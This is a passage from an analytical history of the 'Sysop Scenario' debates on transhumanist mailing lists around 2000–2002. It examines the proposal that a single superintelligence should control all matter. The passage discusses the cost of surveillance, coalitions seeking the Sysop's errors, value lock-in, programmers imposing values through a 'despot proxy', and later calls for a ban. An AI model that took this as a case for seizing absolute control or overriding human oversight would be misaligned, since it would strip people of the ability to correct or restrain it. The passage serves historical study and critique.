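A small calculation shows what the two men disagreed about. Suppose that watching takes a fraction *f* of the computing power being watched, and that the watchers must be watched too. A society that uses 100 units then needs 100*f* units of watching, another 100*f*² to watch those, and so on, which adds up to 100*f*/(1 − *f*). If *f* is a tenth, the total is about 11 units. If *f* is a half, it is 100, as much as everyone else uses. If *f* is 1, the total grows without limit. The Sysop's share of all computing power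 stays at *f* however large the society becomes, so growth alone does not produce Sandberg's outcome.

Sandberg would be right if *f* were already large or rose as society grew. It might rise if the Sysop had to consider how each citizen could affect every other, since ten times as many citizens make about a hundred times as many pairs. It need not rise if the Sysop only checked requests to use matter. Atkins's recipes would lower *f* for familiar programs, but they would help least with citizens who keep redesigning themselves, who may need the most watching. Neither man estimated *f*.

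### Learning from disasters

Sandberg preferred a society in an "eternally growing selforganised critical state". The standard example of self-organised criticality is a growing sandpile, where most added grains cause a small slide or none, but occasionally one sets off a large avalanche. Sandberg accepted that disasters would happen in such a society, but expected countermeasures to emerge too. He admitted that his proposal was messy and hard to analyse, and thought this put it at an unfair disadvantage against a Sysop, which is simple to describe only because its complexity is hidden inside the system.

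Atkins said that by a stable state he had meant only a layer of basic services that would stop society from sliding towards extinction. He compared it to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. Both do set limits and leave the rest open, but Americans can amend their Constitution, and ordinary citizens enforce it through the courts and public office.

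The sandpile is less reassuring than Sandberg made it sound, because its avalanches come in all sizes and some run from one side to the other. A society can learn from a disaster only if somebody survives it. Sandberg's proposal therefore depends on people spreading out faster than the worst disasters can. He hinted at this when he spoke of dispersal but did not argue for it. He did question whether any technology is so instantly and thoroughly devastating that as few beings as possible should handle it. Atkins replied that he would dislike even a small catastrophe that killed 100,000 people. Societies have survived worse without a Sysop, so this does not support his claim that the alternative is total death. Atkins made a stronger case when he asked for a worked-out alternative and said that the burden of proof lay equally on both of them.

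### A guard that has to keep changing

Atkins's view that the Sysop need only match the most complex single entity overlooked the possibility of conspiracy. Jim Fehlinger had observed on the same list on 15 March 2001 that citizens could conspire, so the Sysop would have to out-think any group of them. If they wanted more computing power or greater numbers, it would have to keep enhancing itself, perhaps for ever. Yet it could never give up its duty as protector and mediator, which made it more rigid than the people it protected. He wondered whether the strain might eventually make it "a little dotty".

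The Sysop's control of the hardware would give it some advantage over conspirators, since it could read their plans and stop their processors, but it would still have to understand what it read.

Yudkowsky answered that a failing Sysop would give up the role. That covers a failure of the arrangement, but Fehlinger was asking about a failure of the Sysop's mind. The Sysop would then have to notice the problem using the same judgement that had gone wrong.

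He had given a better answer the previous November, in a message to both lists titled *The mathematics of effective perfection* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He granted that no mind can know itself completely, but argued that its understanding of itself could be "effectively perfect", just as people do not worry that a dropped glass will fall upwards, because the chance is so small, although physics allows it. He also argued that the total risk of a fatal error over infinite time could be made as small as one liked if the mind's memory kept growing.

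The sum works, given his assumptions. Suppose that each extra unit of memory halves the yearly risk of a fatal error, and that a mind aged 1,000 has a one-in-a-million risk that year. If it adds two units every time its age doubles, its risk in year *t* is about 1/*t*². Its total risk over all future years is then only about 0.1%.

Ben Goertzel, who was then building an AI program called Webmind, objected the next day that Yudkowsky had pulled his probabilities "out of a hat". Goertzel also pointed out that minds make more mistakes on tasks that stretch them, and suggested that outsmarting one another might be such a task for superintelligences. Yudkowsky conceded that finding real numbers would be "totally hopeless", but still thought that transhuman minds could solve the problem of sanity "completely and forever". Goertzel's second point is a particular problem for a Sysop because, unlike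 air molecules that could lift a glass only by chance, a coalition of citizens might deliberately search for the error that the Sysop is most likely to make.

A much later analysis by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, *AGI and lock-in*, partly supports Yudkowsky. They argue that institutions run by AI could probably pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Such an institution could store its values with digital error correction, consult freshly reset copies of its original AI on hard decisions, and take majority votes among copies with different experiences. If it started out dominant, it would also have enough resources to watch its rivals. But the surveillance they describe only needs to stop others from overthrowing the institution or escaping, which is much less than preventing every assault. Frequent resets also conflict with Yudkowsky's design. He relied on the Sysop to change its mind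 when it met a good argument, and resets protect the original values against good arguments as well as bad ones.

### Accidents and exploding stars

On SL4 in December 2001, Jeff Bone also raised dangers that don't come from other minds, such as bad weather and earthquakes. On 7 December, he cited an actuary's estimate that people who never aged, fell ill or met deliberate violence would still live only about 600 years on average before an accident killed them. He added that mortality at about 1,200 years "approaches 100%".

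The second figure is too pessimistic. If the risk is constant and the mean lifespan is 600 years, the chance of living to age *t* is e^(−*t*/600). About 13.5% of people would therefore still be alive at 1,200 years, and the proportion would fall to 1% only at about 2,760 years.

Brian Atkins, whom Bone quoted, said that preventing "99.999% of bad stuff" was a worthy goal, and that even 10% would be worth having. Preventing 10% of fatal accidents would raise the mean lifespan from 600 years to 667. Preventing 99.999% would raise it to 60 million years, and about 98% of people would reach their millionth birthday. Their chance of surviving forever would still be zero, because any constant risk of death, however small, is eventually fatal. Bone was right that nobody can abolish risk, but reducing it would still be worthwhile, as Atkins said.

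Bone suggested that backups might make physical death matter less. Sandberg and Armstrong later analysed this idea in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012). If each copy of a person has an independent chance µ of being destroyed in each period, the chance of losing all *N* copies at once is µ^*N*. The number of copies then needs to grow only with the logarithm of time to leave some chance of surviving for ever. But Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that strike every copy together to be the main danger in practice. Bone had made a related point about the Sysop's hardware, arguing that a civilisation running on one world-sized computer would be in more danger than one spread over a swarm of independent machines.

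Atkins thought a superintelligence could predict earthquakes or prevent them altogether, and that only surprises from outside the Solar System posed a real threat. In a hopeless situation, the Sysop would tell the people affected and let them decide what to do. Bone answered that a useful warning would require very detailed simulation, and that physics limits how accurate such a simulation can be. He listed possible disasters, including a nearby supernova and a cloud of dark matter. He admitted that most were probably fantasy but insisted that there must be whole classes of risk nobody had thought of. Yudkowsky had asked Leitl what the Sysop needed to predict. Natural disasters are part of the answer, because the Sysop cannot prevent them by refusing requests.

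Bone's deeper worry was that people would give up too much for safety. He wrote that there is always a trade-off between safety and liberty, and pointed to what fear was doing to civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September. He thought a superintelligence would inevitably take over, and was more afraid that concern for security would win out over progress. He still called Friendly AI the best shot available and said he was rooting for the Singularity Institute.

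When a risk falls on one person, such as a mountaineer, the Sysop can avoid the trade-off by letting her accept the risk. This fails for shared risks, as one of Bone's own examples shows. He imagined a particle accelerator experiment that destabilises empty space and destroys everything around it. Suppose each experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing this. Only the experimenters have consented to the risk, so a strict Sysop would ban the experiment, along with any other research that carried a similar risk. A lenient Sysop might allow it as negligible, but after a billion experiments the chance of disaster would be about 63%. The Sysop would have to set a limit somewhere in between, and the rule against harming people without their consent does not determine where.

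## Should one mind have this power, and why Yudkowsky withdrew the scenario

Somebody has to set limits like the one on particle experiments, and in the Sysop Scenario a single mind would set them all. Two members of the lists accepted the idea of controlled matter but did not want a ruling mind to control it. Alex Bokov wanted humans to control it together, and Gordon Worley wanted it controlled by rules that no conscious mind administers.

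### EarthWeb and MatterOS

The name EarthWeb comes from a novel by Marc Stiegler in which people solve problems together by betting on the answers. Bokov used it for a worldwide mixture of online discussion, trade, auctions and email that would grow into "an emergent entity in its own right". In September 2000, on a smaller mailing list called transadmin, he asked how much intelligence was needed to guard the world. An EarthWeb would be less clever than a superintelligence, but it would need very little new technology. He also thought its priorities were less likely to conflict with those of humans, because it would consist of humans.

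In an answer he forwarded to the Extropians list on 17 September, Yudkowsky wrote that an EarthWeb could accumulate thousands of flashes of genius, but each would still have to fit inside one human head. The EarthWeb would have no way to tell good judgement from bad except by asking more humans. Betting markets, or "idea futures", help because people who bet badly lose money and therefore influence. But Yudkowsky thought these markets would need several rounds of similar questions, with answers that everyone could check.

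A simple model supports him. Suppose prejudiced bettors hold 90% of the money and give a 20% chance to each event that later happens, while well-informed bettors hold the rest and give it 80%. If everyone splits their money across the possible outcomes in proportion to those chances, each settled bet makes the informed bettors four times richer relative to the others. After two bets, the informed bettors hold 64% of the money. But people may get only one chance to find out whether a superintelligence is friendly, and if it is not, nobody will survive to collect any winnings.

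On 19 September, Bokov took the argument further on the Extropians list by imagining that humans, AIs or both together would design "MatterOS", a general-purpose operating system for matter that would enforce whatever its operator wanted. He did not see why enforcement should be harder when the operator was a human consensus, expressed through markets and reputations, than when it was an AI. This was a good question because it separated the power to enforce rules from the right to make them, both of which the Sysop would have.

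Yudkowsky replied two hours later that this was too much power for any group of humans, "even (or especially) an entire planetary group". He worried less that power would corrupt people than that even benevolent people, himself included, were "just not that smart". He also expected the system to fail. Programmers could not yet secure Java sandboxes, which isolate untrusted code, and Bokov wanted them to secure a whole Solar System. Yudkowsky predicted that the "first woodpecker that came along" would end up with root permissions, meaning complete control, alluding to an old joke that if builders worked the way programmers do, the first woodpecker would destroy civilisation. Anyone who wrote a superintelligence could also use it to take over a MatterOS that was not itself superintelligent.

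The security argument is strong against a MatterOS that humans write by themselves. But if a superintelligence could build a secure system for its own use, it could presumably build one that takes orders from a market. That leaves only the objection that humans would give it bad orders. The same programmers who could not secure a sandbox would also have to write the seed AI. Yudkowsky answered in his message of 9 June 2002 that a mind can catch its makers' mistakes, provided it "can see the mistake as a mistake". However, an AI with flawed goals may see nothing wrong with them.

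Samantha Atkins defended EarthWeb on 23 September. She argued that it could include non-human agents, and that with an AI, people know only what goes in at the beginning. She accepted that a Sysop might keep people from killing one another, but she did not see how it would make them wiser, and she thought having a protector might take away some of their reason to improve. Yudkowsky answered that a technological civilisation has only two states that are stable over millions of years, superintelligence and the extinction of all life, including bacteria. He considered EarthWeb neither of these, and so at best a transitional stage.

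The stage still has some value, since Atkins wanted EarthWeb to get people through the dangers of the next few decades. Yudkowsky had conceded on 19 September that one could argue for it on those grounds, although he expected the first versions to consist of six billion people shouting their prejudices.

The more general question of whether many judges are better than one came up on the Extropians list in June 2002. Yudkowsky told Eugene Leitl that a moral system is the same however many nodes it runs on. That is true of exact copies, but judges who make mistakes independently can correct one another. If three such judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the judges share a prejudice, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about EarthWeb. His argument against dividing control of the hardware itself was better. He wrote the next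 day that if several parties had root access, the social rules needed to keep them from harming one another might be harsh enough to leave everyone with fewer choices.

### Unix Reality

On Unix computers, root permissions belong to an account called "root". Worley, who had objected to the Sysop in March 2001, later proposed a "Unix Reality", in which something still enforces the rules but root is not a conscious process. Yudkowsky discussed the idea in a message to SL4 that he forwarded to the Extropians on 6 December 2001. He thought it was psychologically better than the Sysop, because people would see definite rules and no mind, and conclude that they were probably safe. He also thought it was less plausible, but did not say why.

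One likely reason is that applying the Sysop's rule requires judgement. An operating system can keep one program out of another's memory by comparing addresses, but the Sysop would have to understand consent to tell a surgeon from a murderer who might make the same cut. Although it might be able to do this without being conscious, it would need much of the intelligence that makes it frightening.

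If root really were just a set of rules, nobody would be anyone's master, but people couldn't argue with the rules, and a mistake in them might be permanent.

### Trusting the mind and its makers

On 14 September 2000, Samantha Atkins told the Extropians that a Sysop would have to settle human disputes without any experience of being human. If its makers trained it to model people well enough to judge wisely, it might pick up some of their troubles. She added that its builders would set its first goals, and people might not discover until too late that some of those goals were dangerous. Five days later, she asked how Yudkowsky would define individual rights, and what a friendly Sysop would do when people rebelled against it, as she was sure some would.

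Yudkowsky told Atkins on 23 September that her ideas about empathy were "flat wrong". He said a programmer has to think like an AI to empathise with it, but an AI does not have to think like a human to understand humans. He gave little argument for this, but a vet can treat a sick horse without having been a horse, so Atkins's first point is not decisive. Her point about goals is stronger, because a mind can understand people perfectly without caring what happens to them. Yudkowsky agreed with that. He wrote that greater intelligence brings the ability to make friendlier decisions but not the tendency, and that he had confused the two in the 1990s. The tendency would therefore have to come from the design.

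Robert Bradbury was more concerned with who held the power. In December 2001, he asked the Extropians to choose between "a democracy of power" and "a delegation of power". Yudkowsky replied that people living under a Sysop could still redesign their own minds without help, though he did not recommend it. He argued that someone who rewires her own neurons with unthinking tools can make only the changes she can manage alone, while a sympathetic superintelligence could offer her many others. He may have been right about that, but Bradbury had asked about sharing power, and having more options would not give the citizens any share of it.

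Leitl made the sharpest accusation in June 2002, again on the Extropians list. He said that a very small group would write its own idea of consensus into a runaway seed AI, and then enforce it through a "despot proxy". Yudkowsky called this a misrepresentation. When humanity's entire future is at stake, he wrote, any personal influence is undue influence, and even a two-thirds vote of every sentient being on Earth could be morally wrong. He wanted nobody to be able to tell from looking at the AI that its programmer enjoyed Terry Pratchett's novels. Leitl was not persuaded and replied, "If you make it, it's most assuredly yours."

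On 9 June, Yudkowsky described how he hoped to prevent this. The AI would study its programmers' moral judgements and work out the process that produced them. It would then adopt the process rather than the judgements, leaving out anything specific to those programmers. For example, if a programmer told the AI that a certain war was just, it would work out how she reached that view, discard whatever came from her upbringing or her party, and perhaps conclude that she was wrong. The programmers would serve only as samples of humanity, so the AI would have no special reason to listen to Yudkowsky if Leitl was saner.

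It is hard to decide what is specific to the programmers. If everyone on a small team shares a belief, the AI cannot tell from the team alone whether the rest of humanity shares it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a related criticism of *Creating Friendly AI* in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). (SIAI was the Singularity Institute.) He argued that an AI would have to know most humans very well to separate what all humans have in common from individual personality, and that this would take superintelligence. Until then, the programmers would choose the values that guided its learning. Yudkowsky's reply to Leitl describes an AI that would not be a proxy, but gives little reason to think that anyone could build one.

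### The tribal chief

By December 2001 the name was also in dispute. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, listed alternatives on SL4, including "Monitor", "Custodian", "Protector" and "Steward". He added that the idea "remains rather offensive however it's parsed". Yudkowsky rejected every alternative except possibly "Protector", because the others suggested political and moral authority among humans. He thought a rational discussion should start from a neutral term. But "Sysop" was already a title for people in authority, so it wasn't neutral. On 6 December Yudkowsky called the scenario "unfortunately monikered".

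Yudkowsky thought names were only part of the problem. He argued that because our ancestors met only human minds, and humans meddle, people who hear about a mind in charge of everything imagine the most extreme possible tribal chief and expect it to boss them around. He compared this to an optical illusion, which persists however often someone explains it. He had made the same point more briefly in March 2000, when he replied "How fortunate that the Sysop is not a monkey" to sayke's doubt that a theocracy would be stable "from a monkey point of view".

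He argued that a superintelligence with no desire to control people could be as reliable a safeguard against interference as a physical impossibility. It would have no interest in people's sex lives, so their midnight meetings would be as safe from its interference as if they took place beyond the reach of any signal from the Solar System. He compared it to a law of physics, which does not decide to interfere with a falling rock.

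This may explain why people object to the Sysop, but it does not show that they are wrong. People may have evolved to fear snakes easily, but some snakes are venomous. An instinct formed among humans would mislead people about the Sysop only if its motives differed from human ones in the right way, which is what the critics doubted. Yudkowsky argued that such a mind was possible, but his comparison with physics requires more than possibility. People trust gravity because they have watched it work all their lives, while in 2001 nobody had observed a superintelligence.

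The comparison to physical laws also conflicts with another of his assurances, that a Sysop would give up the role if it found good reason to, because physical laws do not change in response to reasons. He could reply that the Sysop's ultimate goals would be fixed and its rules would be open to revision, but then the outcome would depend on whether its makers got the goals right.

The diagnosis that critics mistook the Sysop for a human chief also doesn't fit most of the objections. It fits Bradbury's remark that he did not favour "court politics". But Samantha Atkins feared that the Sysop would be too unlike a human to understand people, which is the opposite of mistaking it for a chief. Anders Sandberg argued that a ruler could never gather enough information, an objection that would apply even to a completely selfless ruler. Leitl's accusation was about the programmers, who were human,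 so it was appropriate to judge them with an instinct for judging powerful humans.

### From instructions to "junked"

Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute changed their description of the Sysop several times. All of these messages appeared on the Extropians list:

| Date | Status of the Sysop |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2000 | Yudkowsky calls building a seed AI "with Sysop instructions" before 2015 a realistic possibility |
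| 18 September 2000 | Yudkowsky proposes building a Sysop "instructed to be friendly" |
| 15 March 2001 | Yudkowsky says that nobody would program a Sysop: it is a Friendly superintelligence that has decided to act as one, and the scenario is his "prediction" |
| 3 August 2001 | Brian Atkins says the Institute "pretty much wiped out" references to it on its website months earlier, and now speaks of a "Transition Guide" |
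| 6 December 2001 | Yudkowsky tells readers to consider the scenario "junked" |
| 9 June 2002 | Yudkowsky says he should never have raised the subject |

The main substantive change came between September 2000 and March 2001, when the Sysop went from something the programmers would ask for to something the AI might choose. This fits Yudkowsky's later view that programmers should not impose their own preferences on the future.

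Atkins's announcement in August was about publicity. He was answering Sandberg's warning that opponents could use the scenario to portray transhumanists as the mad scientists of films. The withdrawal was incomplete, because *Creating Friendly AI*, dated that June, still described the Sysop at length.

In December Yudkowsky wrote that he was giving up because he apparently could not explain the scenario to "a substantial minority of human beings, including Extropian Elders". He did not say that any objection had persuaded him. The SL4 message he forwarded a few minutes later still defended the scenario as evidence that there were "no known unsolvable problems" on the way to the Singularity, because it offered at least one comprehensible solution if advanced minds could remain hostile to one another. He had withdrawn the scenario as a way of explaining his ideas, but he still believed much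 of the thinking behind it. In June 2002 he was still arguing that people would have more choices inside a friendly singleton.

In the message that withdrew the scenario, Yudkowsky wrote in capital letters that it had "nothing to do with" the Singularity, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI. This is historically wrong, because he had proposed to build the Sysop in 2000 and in March 2001 had called it "a consequence of Friendliness given my model of reality". Near the end of the withdrawal message he was more accurate. He said there that beliefs about the Sysop depended on beliefs about the Singularity, but not the other way round, so someone could want a Friendly AI without expecting it to become a Sysop.

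Even so, the two remained connected in practice. In June 2002 Yudkowsky told Leitl that a seed AI team must build an AI that could serve as a singleton if necessary. The programmers would have to make it safe enough to hold absolute power, even if it never took it.

Calling the Sysop a prediction does not relieve its builders of responsibility either, because anyone who expects an AI to take control of the Solar System and builds it anyway has accepted that outcome on everyone's behalf. Brian Atkins told SL4 in December 2001 that the Institute was "not about building a Sysop", and that the seed mind would decide what to become and, if it stayed Friendly, would not choose anything that wasn't worth the risks. Jeff Bone thought this sounded tautological. Leitl put the objection best in June 2002, when he told Yudkowsky that making an entity which decides is itself a decision.

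Yudkowsky's best defence was that refusing to build a Friendly AI also gambled with everyone's future, because he saw only two possible outcomes: a successful Singularity or extinction. If building one offered the best chance of survival, that would justify it. Leitl thought people could improve their chances by stopping anyone from building a seed AI until they had uploaded themselves and could be its equals. Yudkowsky, who wanted to get AI research right rather than relinquish it, replied that restrictions would slow nonprofit and university research first, then commercial research, then military research, and would slow democracies before rogue states.

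### Politics, Collective Volition and a ban

Hibbard returned to regulation in 2003. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable, and relied on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle friendliness well. Hibbard called this a fundamental error. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers rather than a researcher's $5,000 machine. Corporations and governments would own them and give them values that served profit or political and military power. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development. He also accused the Institute of "contempt for the democratic process".

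Yudkowsky answered that May with a demand much like his Standing Challenge about freedom. He asked for one regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the probable danger of unregulated AI, not on having all the answers, but he wrote a draft regulation when the Institute asked for one. Yudkowsky's request for details was fair, but he had not met the same standard when he left the AI to work out the content of friendliness.

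In 2004 Yudkowsky published a new theory, "Collective Volition". Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) describes it as a "really powerful optimization process" that would predict what humanity as a whole would want. If the predictions agreed well enough, they would supply the values of a superintelligence; otherwise, the process might decide not to create one. This answered Leitl more directly than before, since the values would come from everybody. Like Worley's root, the process would not be sentient.

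Hibbard thought the new theory was an improvement but doubted that the predictions would ever agree. He preferred a superintelligence that kept interacting with people to one that calculated their wishes in advance. He also asked what would stop others from building a superintelligence by different means if the process produced a decision against it. The Sysop had been Yudkowsky's answer to that question. Hibbard complained that under the new theory, people were still supposed to ignore politics, and he expected the United States government to take over any small group that came close to success. He pointed out that in 1977 the government had stopped George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, from publicising an encryption device after Davida applied for a patent.

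Yudkowsky has since moved much closer to Leitl's position on building AI. By 2024 his institute had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default, and it turned towards governance and public communication. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the institute's president, Nate Soares, and called for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by Axio, accuses Yudkowsky of being as absolutist when he wanted one machine to control everything as when he later wanted no machine at all. Axio remembers hearing him propose a Sysop to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001, and describes the listeners as amused and critical. This is one person's memory from more than twenty years later, and the post wrongly dates the idea to 2001, since Yudkowsky had put it to the Extropians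 by March 2000.

In both periods Yudkowsky believed that a single unfriendly superintelligence could kill everyone, and he looked for the course with the best odds. In 2000 he thought that course was the Sysop, and in 2002 he thought a ban was wishful thinking. Once he expected that anything people built would kill them, even a ban that might fail became the better choice. The charge of absolutism does not account for this change in his expectations.

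A ban on building superintelligence leaves the decision to humans, whom Yudkowsky had refused to trust with MatterOS. In September 2000 he had accepted that people would have to rely on human intelligence until the Singularity, and a ban would prolong that period. It would also require some people to stop everyone else from building a superintelligence. That is far less power than control over all matter, but it would need something like the "Turing police" to whom Leitl had wanted to report Yudkowsky.
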